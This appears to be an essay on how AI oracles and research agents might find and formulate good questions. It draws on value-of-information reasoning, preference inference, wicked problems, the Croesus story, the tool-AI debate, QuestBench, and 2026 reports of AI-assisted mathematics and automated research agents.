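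Wasserman and Whitcomb come close to this problem in a footnote to the original paradox. The paradox requires that the logician's question be better than asking about hunger directly, because it also reveals which question was best. They note that this depends on "the interests of the questioner", since philosophers who didn't care which question was best would gain nothing extra. They then stipulate that the philosophers do want to know. This is reasonable in a puzzle about self-reference, but it means that the comparison on which the paradox rests can't be made without specifying somebody's interests.

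The four papers also disagree on whose interests count. Markosian's philosophers want to learn about something important and "intrinsically interesting", which is not the same as wanting to benefit. Sider measures a question by how much the human race would gain from the answer. Varzi adds children and later generations, and Wasserman and Whitcomb ask for an experience that benefits the people who are listening. Both the philosophers in the story and the town could get a different answer under each standard. The most beneficial truth might well be that there is lead in the well if "us" means the people of the town, but if it means humanity, the oracle should probably talk about something else, which would leave the town's children drinking the contaminated water.

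Even so, asking the oracle has an advantage, because it can rank questions using answers the town doesn't have. The town has to average over the answers it might get, and on the original payoffs it expects to gain 3.2 from asking about the cause. An oracle that already knows the cause also knows the actual gain, which is 8 if the cause is mould and nothing if it is the well, since the town was going to replace the well anyway. If the well was to blame and the town had only one question, asking about the cause would waste it, and only the oracle could know that. The oracle could also recommend a question about something no one in the town had thought of.

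An oracle with enough knowledge could therefore supply the whole list of possibilities and their true probabilities. But the payoffs depend on how much the town minds a sick child compared with a large bill, which the oracle can't learn from chemistry or medicine. Somebody has to tell the oracle this, or it has to work it out from what it knows about people.

One entry in *Contest* combines the two. The oracle would predict what a human committee would recommend doing next, which could be to ask the oracle another question. The committee could also give each predicted outcome a numerical score. The oracle would then choose its own questions, but according to the committee's idea of what was worth knowing.

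### Learning what people care about

The natural reply is that an oracle could learn people's interests as it learns everything else. Some AI systems already do a simple version of this. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps a list of things its user might want, with a probability for each. For every question it could ask the user, it works out how much the answer would improve its choice, then subtracts a fixed penalty for bothering the user. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if none is above zero. An oracle that worked like this might first ask the town whether it could afford both remedies. If it could, the oracle would know that naming the cause wouldn't help with the decision.

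*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its system can't look inside the simulated user it is helping, so it uses a second language model to guess how such a user would reply. The paper also shows that if asking carries no penalty and the system learns nothing from acting, the advantage of asking over acting is the expected information gain about what the user wants. So information gain has a role here, but the system first needs a list of things the user might want.

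Such a system needs to know what the people it serves can do, because a fact about the well is worthless to a town that can't replace it or buy bottled water. It also has to predict what they would do without the answer. Given the town's payoffs, the answer "the well" is worth nothing only because the town would have chosen option A anyway, and the same answer would be worth 6 to a town about to choose B.

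An oracle has to know what people value, and it can't learn this just by watching them. Suppose a council has put off testing the wells for lead for ten years. The council may not care much about children's health, it may care a great deal but badly underestimate the danger, or it may know the danger and keep postponing an unpleasant job. If the oracle settled on the first explanation, it would put lead far down its list of questions, but either of the others would lead it to put the question at the top.

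*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. Any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them, and more observation doesn't single one out. Preferring the simplest combination doesn't help either, because some simple combinations are badly wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) gives an extreme example. The theory that someone wants good outcomes and is fairly competent fits their behaviour no better than the theory that they want the exact opposite and reliably do the worst possible job of getting it.

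To rule out such theories, the oracle needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, for example about which kinds of behaviour are mistakes. These make the problem more manageable. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that an algorithm could deduce what people want from both how they behave and how they depart from perfect rationality. In the council's case, the oracle would need the information that committees tend to put off unpleasant jobs, and the assumption that this is a weakness rather than what the council really wants.

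People can also say what they want, and a language model has read a vast number of such statements. Taking people at their word is itself a normative assumption, but most of them would accept it. It works better for broad priorities than for exact trade-offs. People find it hard to say how many recoveries would justify leaving the school roof unrepaired, and they may answer differently if the oracle rewords the question.

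An oracle can often rank questions without exact figures. Asking about the cause of the illness is more useful than asking about the mayor's coin under any payoffs that would make the town choose one remedy for the well and another for mould. The oracle only has to know that the town would switch remedies, not that a particular outcome is worth 8. Almost any view of what people care about would put thirty sick children ahead of library loans. For easy comparisons like these, the reply seems right: an oracle could learn enough about human interests to choose sensibly, whether or not it has interests of its own.

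The difficulty is greatest where people's interests conflict. If the well belongs to a dairy that employs a tenth of the town, the parents may want to ask about the water first and the owner may want to start with the mould. An oracle could understand both perfectly and work out the best question for each. But to recommend one question to the whole town, it would need to know how much weight to give each side, and it wouldn't find that out by learning more about either.

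## Stating the question, and noticing what the answer leaves out

Once the town has decided to look into its sick children, somebody has to turn that concern into a question. This last stage of problem finding, question formulation, seems the easiest to share with an oracle, because the user already has a concern and the oracle can help word it. How much the oracle can take over depends on what people commit themselves to when they choose one wording over another.

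### What a question fixes

Early AI programs make these commitments easy to see, because programmers had to type in every one of them. Simon lists what the General Problem Solver, a program he helped write, needed before it could start. For the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat, it needed a test for a solution (everyone is on the far bank), terms for describing each situation (who is on which bank, and where the boat is) and a set of permitted moves. It also needed a list of the ways two situations could differ and a table of which moves would reduce each difference.

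Nobody types in such a table for an oracle, but the wording of a question settles many of the same things. It determines what counts as an answer, what may vary, what stays constant, and how the question describes its subject. Here are three questions the town might ask:

| Question | What counts as an answer | What may vary | What stays constant | The children appear as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an infection that would explain all these cases? | Yes or no | Which infection | All the cases share one cause | Patients with symptoms |
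| What do the sick children have in common that their healthy classmates lack? | A difference between two groups | Homes, food, water, classrooms | The outbreak is real | Members of a group |
| Are more children ill than in earlier springs, or is the new nurse writing down more complaints? | A comparison of records | How the nurse keeps records | What counts as a complaint | Entries in a book |

None of these questions is neutral. If the well is to blame, the truthful answer to the first is "no". The second can lead to the well, but if the nurse's record-keeping explains the rise, people who ask it will look for the cause of an outbreak that never happened. Asking the third would reveal that mistake, but if the rise is real, the answer won't point to the cause.

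Yang and colleagues similarly describe a stated task as a problem together with a representation, an objective, a set of tools and an evaluator. They point out that a fixed representation can't express a variable it omits, so searching harder within it doesn't help. If the clinic's files have no entry for water supply, an oracle could compare the children by every combination of age, school and doctor without finding the well.

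### Does stating the problem already solve it?

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argue that for most questions of public policy, nobody can state the problem first and solve it afterwards. They call such problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and contrast them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation or finding the structure of a chemical compound.

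Rittel and Webber start from the information a planner would need. A planner trying to understand poverty might begin with low incomes, which could come from a weak regional economy, a lack of skills, or poor health. If the cause is a lack of skills, the planner needs to know about schools, and if it is poor health, about clinics. Each request for information makes sense only to someone who already has a remedy in mind, so a complete statement of the problem would require a list of every conceivable remedy. They conclude that "to find the problem is thus the same thing as finding the solution".

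They illustrate this with a chain of diagnoses. A planner who decides that poor mental health services are part of the problem has thereby proposed to improve them. If the services are poor because there are too few community centres, the proposal becomes to provide more. If the treatment in the centres is inadequate, the proposal becomes to train the staff better.

Rittel and Webber go too far in equating the statement of a problem with its solution. "Lead from the well is making the children ill" rules out antibiotics, but it doesn't settle whether the town should choose a new well, filters or bottled water. They themselves describe the step from "poor services" to "improve the services" as trivial. Their examples support the weaker claim that a statement of the problem excludes many remedies before anybody has compared them. This matters for an oracle because a town that asks how to make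 the new nurse keep better records may get excellent advice about record-keeping without learning that its water contains lead.

Rittel and Webber think that people state a problem using the explanation that suits their intentions and the actions open to them. Street crime, for example, might result from too few police, too many police, too many guns or too little opportunity. They add that members of an organisation tend to see its problems on a level below their own, so a police chief who has to say what is wrong with the police will probably ask for better equipment.

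Simon's paper on ill-structured problems came out in the same year. He agreed that the statement of a problem and its solution develop together, but he didn't find this alarming. One of his examples is an account, then about fifty years old, by Sir Oswyn Murray of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord began by stating in general terms the speed, range, armour and fighting power he wanted. The Director of Naval Construction turned this into several provisional schemes, each with a forecast of size and cost, and the Sea Lords agreed on the general lines only after they had seen these. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and signalling then added their requirements. Towards the end, some of these requirements usually turned out to clash, and the departments met to work out compromises.

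So the Sea Lords' first request was far too vague to build from, and the people answering it supplied much of the detail. An oracle could do the same with a vague request from the town by drafting several versions of the problem and describing what each would probably lead to and cost.

Simon disagrees with Rittel and Webber mainly about what happens when the first statement of a problem is wrong. Simon's architect can rub out a line and draw another. Rittel and Webber had in mind freeways and school curricula, where every attempt changes people's lives and nobody can build the road to see how it works. An oracle that only answers questions is more like the architect, because it can work through ten versions of the problem before anybody digs a well. Rittel and Webber wanted planning to be an argument in which the participants gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution.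 This resembles the long, undirected conversation that the early rules for oracles banned.

Simon also noticed that the answerer shapes the result more subtly, through the order in which it works. An architect who designs the front of a house before the rooms will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms. In a conversation, the oracle may well decide which part of a vague request to clear up first. If it begins with the budget, the town may never hear about remedies it can't currently afford, including some it might have raised money for.

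### A chessboard with two corners missing

An answerer can also reformulate a problem that is already fully stated. For example, a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off has 62 squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board?

The 31 dominoes would cover exactly as many squares as the board has left, since 31 × 2 = 62, and most people start by trying to lay them out. They fail, but a failed attempt proves very little. There are 12,988,816 ways to cover an undamaged board, so it is natural to suspect that some arrangement will work on the damaged one.

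The proof appears once the solver pays attention to the colours. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so the damaged board has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so every domino covers one of each. Thirty dominoes would therefore cover all 30 squares of one colour and leave two of the other. Those two can't be neighbours, so the last domino doesn't fit.

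The puzzle doesn't require a coloured board. On a plain board, the solver would have to add the colours, at least mentally. The colours don't change the goal or the permitted moves, but they let the solver count up to 32 squares of each colour instead of searching through a vast number of arrangements. Writing about proofs in logic, Simon makes the general point that a problem that is hopeless in its original terms may be easy for a solver who brings in knowledge expressed in other terms.

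The solver found a much better way of looking at the question the puzzle's setter had asked. An oracle could reframe a puzzle like this without asking permission, because the original question still gets answered and anybody can check the proof. But in the town, replacing "Is it an infection?" with "What do the sick children have in common?" changes what counts as an answer, so the oracle would need to know that the doctor would welcome the change.

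We can also use the colours to answer a question that isn't part of the puzzle, which is what other pairs of squares we could remove and still cover the rest with dominoes. The task is always impossible if the two squares are the same colour, for the reason just given, and always possible if they are different colours. This is because a closed loop can pass through all 64 squares once, moving from neighbour to neighbour. The colours alternate along the loop, so removing one square of each colour leaves only stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes can cover end to end.

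A mathematician would probably be delighted to get this result along with the answer, but someone who only wanted to settle a bet might stop reading after "no".

### Croesus and the follow-up question

The best-known case of an oracle's answer leaving something out comes from the Greek historian Herodotus. Croesus, the king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, was thinking of attacking Persia. He first tested several oracles by having messengers ask them what he was doing on a particular day. The oracle at Delphi correctly replied that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot, so he asked it whether he should go to war. Delphi replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire, but did not say which one. Croesus attacked Persia and lost, and the empire he destroyed was his own.

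Croesus later sent messengers to Delphi to complain. The priestess answered that he should have asked whether the god meant Croesus's own empire or that of Cyrus, the Persian king. She said the fault was his, since he had neither understood the reply nor asked again.

Croesus's test of the oracles was sensible, but it could only show whether an oracle knew things. The question about the pot had one recognisable answer, whereas the reply about the war would be true whoever won. Croesus also asked whether his reign would last long. Delphi advised him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, and he took this to mean never. The mule turned out to be Cyrus, whose parents came from different peoples. So advice to ask more questions wouldn't have been enough. Croesus needed to ask "whose empire?", and he could only have thought of that if he had noticed that the empire in the reply might be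 his own.

Blaming him seems unfair if the oracle could foresee how he would read the reply, and that he would stay at home if he read it the other way. Adding the word "yours" would have prevented the misreading. An AI system could check whether the user might understand its answer in two ways and would act differently on each. If so, it should say which one it means. In a case like this, the user need not think of the follow-up question.

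### What should a system mention unasked?

The check works for Croesus because there were only two empires to consider. In 2012, a public argument between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the same issue for plans with thousands of consequences.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces Karnofsky's criticism that the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group, had neglected what he called tool AI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An agent and a tool both work out which action would score highest, but the agent then carries it out, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. The tool may misunderstand a question,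 but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, because no part of the program is trying to bring anything about. If more data would help, the tool can list what to collect and explain why.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool that only displays its conclusions from the oracles people were then discussing, which he understood as goal-driven systems locked in a box. Such a tool is still an oracle in the broad sense, since it affects the world only through its answers.

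In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described how people might use a tool AI. The program would compute a plan, print it in readable form, and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" People would study the answers, adjust the program until the plan looked safe and desirable, and then carry out the plan by other means. To make the proposal precise, he based it on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, though he wasn't recommending AIXI itself.

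The most relevant objection in Yudkowsky's (2012) *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* concerns the word "effect". He argued that somebody who asks about a plan's effects on something wants to hear about "the effects I care about". Suppose there are two ways to get his grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. Or suppose a plan frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A system that doesn't know that people value music might not list the loss as an effect. It could report every changed file to be safe, but then it would be unclear whether to include changes to its own internal files. A complete report would never end, because every action has so many consequences.

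Yudkowsky requires that the system's descriptions never lump together two outcomes that people would value very differently. "The grandmother is safe" fails this requirement because it fits both the plan that saves the music and the plan that burns it.

Karnofsky replied that this sounded hard in the abstract, but that ordinary software had done it repeatedly. He couldn't follow Google Maps's internal calculations, but its map let him understand the route and its consequences. He thought developers could keep building such displays and improving them through use, and that this would be faster and safer than trying to prove a system safe before running it.

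He was right that a display can be useful without being complete. But route maps work well partly because their designers know what most drivers care about, such as time, distance and traffic. For an unusual plan, nobody has listed what people will care about. With Karnofsky's blank, the user has to think of the music before asking about it. The town could ask how a new well would affect the children's health, the budget and the road outside the school, and still not learn that the new well would dry up a neighbour's.

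Yudkowsky's example is dated in one respect, because a modern language model, trained on a great deal of text about people and their record collections, could easily predict that the grandmother would mind. Selection is harder, because the same model could predict hundreds of other things that somebody might mind. If it lists them all, the neighbour's well may be item 140, and the town may stop reading at item 12. To avoid this, the model has to pick out what this particular user would want to know and hasn't already considered.

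This complicates Karnofsky's division between calculating and reporting, because choosing what to report involves predicting how people will react to it. The system still need not have goals of its own, since a program could estimate what the user would want to hear without being rewarded for what the user then does.

### Can language models tell what is missing?

A system can also fill gaps by asking the user. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether language models could pick the right question when a problem lacked one necessary fact. Their simplest example is that Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has now. With *x*₀ for the eggs she started with, *x*₁ for those she ate and *y* for those left,

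*y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ and *x*₁ = 1.

Nobody can work out *y* without *x*₀, so the right question is how many eggs Janet had at the start. Li and colleagues call a problem underspecified if the known values and the constraints don't determine the target. They used only problems in which learning one more value would be enough. A problem with three missing facts turns into one of these once somebody has asked for two of them, so the scores should be an upper limit on how models would do when more is missing.

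The benchmark has three main types of problem:

- In the logic problems, the model gets rules about an imaginary person called Alice (for example, if she is jittery and strange, then she is stubborn) and has to decide which of her other traits to ask about.
- In the planning problems, it has to find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks, but it can't see part of the starting position.
- The maths problems are grade-school exercises with one number removed, either in words or as equations.

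In each case, the model chose its question from a list. The models included GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an experimental Gemini 2.0 model. The best of them chose correctly more than 80% of the time on the maths problems, but only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning.

Part of this gap comes from the number of options, which averaged 3.5 for the maths problems, about 38 for logic and 46 for planning. Random guessing would take about six tries to find a right question in the average logic problem and more than eighteen in planning, so getting it right first time in 40–50% of cases is far better than chance. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what systems can do in late 2026.

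Models often failed to choose the right question even for problems they could solve when they had all the facts. Psychologists found a similar gap between solving and finding problems in teenagers and artists, though the models were tested on a much smaller part of problem finding. In the planning problems, the models also tended not to choose "not sure" even when the list offered it. This matters because a user who has left something out would want a system to notice before it answers.

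QuestBench is also easier than the town's situation because every problem comes with a fixed target. The model has to work out what it needs to know to find *y*, but never whether *y* is worth finding. If the doctor's target is "Which infection is it?", a model that was perfect at this task might ask her for blood tests and travel histories, which would be relevant to the wrong question. Li and colleagues also deliberately left out ambiguity, where the words fit several problems that each have an answer. The reply to Croesus was ambiguous in this way, so a high score wouldn't show that a model could have helped him.

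### Recognising a better question

To help with a mistaken target, a system has to challenge the question it is given. Yang and colleagues think that a system for scientific discovery should sometimes reject or rewrite what people ask, and they give three grounds. The question may be too broad, such as how to keep the town healthy. It may target a stand-in for what people care about, such as how to reduce absences, when the school could lower the count by no longer recording them. Or it may be one that the available measurements can't settle, such as whether lead caused one child's headache on a particular day. A language model could probably often spot all three from the wording and a little background.

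*Towards AI Agents Supported Research Problem Formulation* (Pereira, Mendez, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical, more cooperative arrangement for software engineering research. An AI system fills in a first draft of a form that divides a research problem into seven parts: the practical problem, its context, its effects, the practitioners it concerns, the evidence, the objective and the research questions. Researchers and practitioners then correct the draft together. In the paper's scenario, a researcher reports that data scientists write hard-to-maintain code. The system supplies similar cases and examples of failures, and suggests more specific questions, such as which design practices data scientists commonly neglect.

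The proposal is plausible, but Pereira and colleagues describe a scenario, not an experiment. In it, the system is helpful at every step, and nobody has to deal with a well-written draft that states the wrong problem. The system also simulates how a technical lead, a data scientist and a product manager would rate the problem's value, and the simulated ratings support going ahead. Real practitioners might have said that the code was fine and that their deadlines were the problem. The researcher provides the complaint that starts the process.

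A conversational oracle could therefore do most of the wording. It could ask for missing facts, point out a second meaning, describe the problem differently, and draft several versions of the question with their likely consequences. The user would still have to bring a concern and recognise when one of the oracle's versions expressed it better. Recognising a better question is usually much easier than inventing one, just as following the chessboard proof is easier than thinking of the colours. The doctor who asked about infections would see at once that comparing sick and healthy children was a better idea, because she wanted the children to get well and infection was only her first guess.

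Other users would find it harder. If an oracle told Rittel and Webber's police chief that his real problem was a lack of jobs for young people, he might reject the suggestion, even if it was correct, because he can't create jobs. He might also be right to reject it, since Rittel and Webber note that the more broadly somebody states a problem, the harder it becomes to act on. They also say that wicked problems have no stopping rule, and that planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Improving a question has no stopping rule either, so the user or the oracle has to decide when the current version is good enough.

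The frightened parent is in the weakest position. She asks what to give her daughter for stomach pain, and the oracle answers correctly, then asks whether other children nearby have the same symptoms. The doctor would consider that question the most important sentence in the reply. The parent has seen only one sick child and wants her to sleep tonight, so she may well type "not that I know of" and go and find the medicine.

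## What happens when AI systems choose their own research questions

The doctor and the frightened parent both brought a concern to the oracle. Since about 2024, researchers have also built AI systems that are given only a broad subject and have to come up with a question, investigate it and write up the result. These systems are agents rather than oracles, because they search the web, download data and run programs. But they are a good test of whether a machine can do the early stages of problem finding at all. An oracle has fewer ways to look for a problem, so if agents couldn't find good ones, oracles probably couldn't either.

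### Three levels of AI involvement

A finished paper rarely makes clear how much of its question came from a machine. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, examine recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They sort the results by where the decisive formulation of the problem came from, using three levels:

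- **Human-formulated:** people give the AI system a target so specific that it only has to look for a solution.
- **AI-refined:** people supply a field, a broad aim or a first question, and the system proposes a subproblem, conjecture or restatement that changes the direction of the research.
- **AI-originated:** people give only broad guidance about the field. The system identifies a question and explains why it is new and important before anyone selects it.

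If the town's doctor asks whether lead would explain the symptoms, her question is human-formulated. If she asks which infection is spreading, and the system suggests comparing the children's water supplies instead, the new question is AI-refined. If the council asks only for research into the town's health, and the system replies that thirty children have the same unexplained symptoms and somebody should find out why, the question is AI-originated.

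A system that is given a problem and only afterward argues persuasively for its importance has not originated it. Tian and Narayanan also exclude close variants of problems that people supplied.

Tian and Narayanan list 24 results, all of them answers to questions that humans formulated. Most of the projects set out to settle a named conjecture, so the researchers naturally began with a question. Tian and Narayanan also describe their cases as illustrative and suspect that some authors might not want to disclose that an AI system came up with their question. The count is therefore better evidence of how information theorists used AI in 2026 than of what the systems could have done.

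### Who posed the problems that AI has solved?

The same pattern holds for the best-known AI results in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

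| Problem | Who posed it | When | Outcome with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann | 1859 | Proved, November 2026 |
| Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller | 1939 | Disproved, July 2026 |
| Is the standard fast Fourier transform the fastest possible? | Many researchers | After 1965 | It is not, October 2026 |
| Undirected multiple-unicast conjecture | Li and Li | 2004 | Disproved, October 2026 |
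| Gaussian completely monotone conjecture | Cheng and Geng | 2015 | Disproved, May 2026 |

All five problems are older than the AI systems that helped settle them, and people often chose which one to attempt. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge, who also disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude, thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, for suggesting the problem.

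The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. For *n* data points, the standard method takes roughly *n* log *n* steps. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes algorithms that OpenAI published on 6 October and that need very slightly fewer steps. In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, Andreas Maier (2026) reports that on 24 November the company proved that the minimum in the standard model of such calculations is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. The second result took little problem finding, whether a person or an AI asked the question, because once somebody had beaten *n* log *n*, the obvious next question was how much further anyone could go.

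OpenAI released hundreds of other results on 6 October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups of results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's account, a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the company published the prompts for only ten of them. For the rest, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt contained just the problem or also hinted at how to solve it.

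The importance of a famous problem is also already established. Williams notes that hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to argue that a proof was worth having. The expected information gain from asking whether the hypothesis was true would not have reflected this importance, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was and would have learned little from a plain "yes". Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. People presumably believed this because so many attempts with existing mathematics had failed.

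Alpöge did some problem finding within the proof. According to his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy setting" and guided the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". This doesn't change the level on Tian and Narayanan's scale, because the theorem to prove stayed the same. But deciding which simpler problem to study is a way of choosing a question, and Alpöge did much of that.

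### Problems found along the way

Claude came closer to choosing its own problem in an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that an employee who is not a mathematician told an unreleased version of the model to "take a real stab" at it, left the mathematical choices to the model, and mostly contributed messages such as "keep going". The first 650 ideas failed. After a prompt to try again, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it made progress on the related question of what share of the relevant zeros can be proven to lie on the line where the hypothesis puts them all. The best proven figure had been 41.6 percent, and Claude raised it to 67.2 percent.

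This probably counts as AI-refined, because the work ended up on a significant subproblem that wasn't in the prompt. But Claude didn't formulate the subproblem, since mathematicians had been gradually raising the figure for years. Anthropic also calls the result an unintended by-product, so it resembles Simon's example of the person who finds gold while picking wildflowers. Claude did recognise that it had found something, though. Its subagents downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already proved the result, and it offered to write a paper.

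In another project, Claude generated many questions within a problem that people had set. A team at Anthropic used it in August 2026 to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. Over eleven days, Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's, and proved them. Deciding what to prove next takes work, but by the standard that Liu applied to Logic Theorist, the intermediate statements were all subproblems of the one Pierre de Fermat posed in the seventeenth century.

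There is much less evidence about problems that an AI system invented. *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten research-level mathematics questions for testing AI systems, treats creating and selecting questions as a separate part of research and leaves it out. It focuses on answers because they are the easiest part to specify and measure.

One partial exception is an agent that, in early 2026, generated 665 research problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. Its developers reported that human checkers found many of the problems unknown to experts and valuable for research. This is encouraging, but people chose the field, and a problem can be unknown because nobody would want to solve it. The evidence would be stronger if mathematicians outside the project started working on the problems.

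King traces machine-made conjectures back to AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, and its successor EURISKO. Both generated new concepts and conjectures instead of fitting formulas to data. King thinks researchers still haven't worked out how a machine can invent concepts that its designers never specified, a challenge the two programs raised.

### An agent that writes its own questions

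*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to let a machine choose the question. Fujimura observes that in earlier demonstrations of automated research, people still chose the research area and which results to present. For example, a system called The AI Scientist worked within a subfield of machine learning that its user had specified, and the team behind its successor picked the most promising outputs to submit to a workshop.

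Fujimura instead gave an agent only a research area setting, meaning a broad instruction about where to look that doesn't name the question, and reported every run of the final system. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and followed a written procedure of about 2,400 words:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind and label them obvious. The agent may still choose one of them, but may not rate it above 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
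2. List at least six technologies from computer science that first became possible around 2024 or later, and describe what each one can do without naming it. Then look for people in other fields who previously couldn't make some judgement because they lacked that ability, check that public data exist, and write at least twelve questions.
3. Put every question through six checks.
4. Search for earlier work on the best five questions, briefly test whether the best three are feasible, and score every candidate from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.
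5. Send the best five to a different AI model for criticism, without revealing the scores.
6. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. Then write down the likely objections to the study before starting it.

Three of the six checks cover whether the study needs the new technology, whether somebody has already applied that technology or another method to the same problem, and whether the answer follows from definitions alone. The other three cover whether public records can confirm any judgements an AI model makes, whether the agent can get the tools it needs, and which decision each possible answer would change, and in which direction.

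The question about decisions applies the idea behind the value of information without using numbers. The check on definitions resembles Wiśniewski's condition that existing knowledge must not already entail an answer. So the procedure puts several theoretical requirements for a good question into practice, although the agent itself judges whether a question meets them.

But the agent starts with a new tool and looks for someone who could use it. Nothing in the procedure requires it to notice that something is wrong. The procedure is more like the oracle contest entry that paired every location with every kind of evidence than like a doctor wondering why so many children are tired.

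### What one sentence can change

Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs, revising the instructions after each one. The table shows four of them.

| What the instructions said about the area | Candidate questions | Question the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both of 2 about mathematics | A version of the birthday problem, a classic puzzle in probability |
| Computer science, for future AI research agents to read | 16 of 19 about AI models or research practice | Do AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis? |
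| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners to read | 11 of 15 about computer systems | How to rank documents in a search system |
| Any field, with a suggestion to consider societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 about societal problems | How to monitor PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, in drinking water |

When the agent was given no research area or procedure, it used only about 12 minutes of the three hours it had, so freedom alone didn't produce an ambitious question.

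The candidates changed most when Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting that the agent could look for societal problems using open data, or propose tools to help solve them. The same model had written no candidates about societal problems in the two previous runs. Now 14 of its 15 candidates were about them, and none matched any from those runs.

It isn't surprising that an agent writes about societal problems after reading a suggestion to do so. Besides adding this suggestion, the new version named different readers and included an instruction not to take topics from the agent's own resource limits. Fujimura describes these results as observations rather than controlled comparisons, and did not try removing the restriction without adding the suggestion.

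A subtler shift in topic coincided with a change in the intended readers. When the instructions said that future AI research agents would read the work, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote mostly about AI models and how to do research. Under similar instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote four such candidates, but it wrote none once the intended readers were people who work in the field. Nobody had told either model to study AI or to avoid it. A user could easily influence an agent's choice of question this way without realising it.

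The agent's working conditions may also have influenced its choice of topics. In the run just before Fujimura added the sentence about society, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or the removal of duplicate data. The instructions limited the agent's storage and computing, and Fujimura suspects that the agent got its topics from those limits. This is at least a little like noticing a problem, since storage was scarce for the agent, though the problem mattered to hardly anyone else.

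If the council told such an agent to study the town's economy, the council would probably never hear about the sick children. Telling the agent to study the town's health might be enough to find them. Fujimura expects that naming a particular field, dataset or decision would make the agent's questions equally specific, but has not tested this.

### Five runs and 77 questions

After the development runs, Fujimura froze the system and reported five consecutive runs, including a pilot that the plan had excluded. Fujimura decided to count the pilot after seeing the results of three later runs, and ended the series one run early. This departed from the plan, as Fujimura discloses, but the pilot had used the same instructions, model and settings as the later runs.

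The instructions specified the research area, a new technology applied to a societal problem. In each of the five runs, the agent took between 33 and 72 minutes to choose a question, then worked for hours on the study. People gave no advice about the research. The agent wrote 77 candidate questions in total, all about society or the environment. Of these, 17 were on the environment, 14 on disasters and water, 12 on food and farming, and 7 on health, and the rest were in five other fields.

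The five questions it chose were narrower than those categories suggest:

- Can satellite data detect a year's gains and losses of tree cover in the United States?
- How much do published weather forecasts for single places reveal about the chance that several of them will pass a temperature threshold together?
- Does returning to the same locations give a better estimate of how the variety of Swiss crops is changing?
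- How should researchers choose training examples so that a mapping program finds small wetlands?
- Do satellite data help to match wetlands that have similar patterns of flooding?

Four of the five studies used data in which an AI model had condensed a year of satellite observations of each place into a short list of numbers. The agent's list of technologies included one such dataset, AlphaEarth, in every run, although no run had access to the others. The last two studies also used the same national inventory of wetlands. The first "obvious" question was about heat every time.

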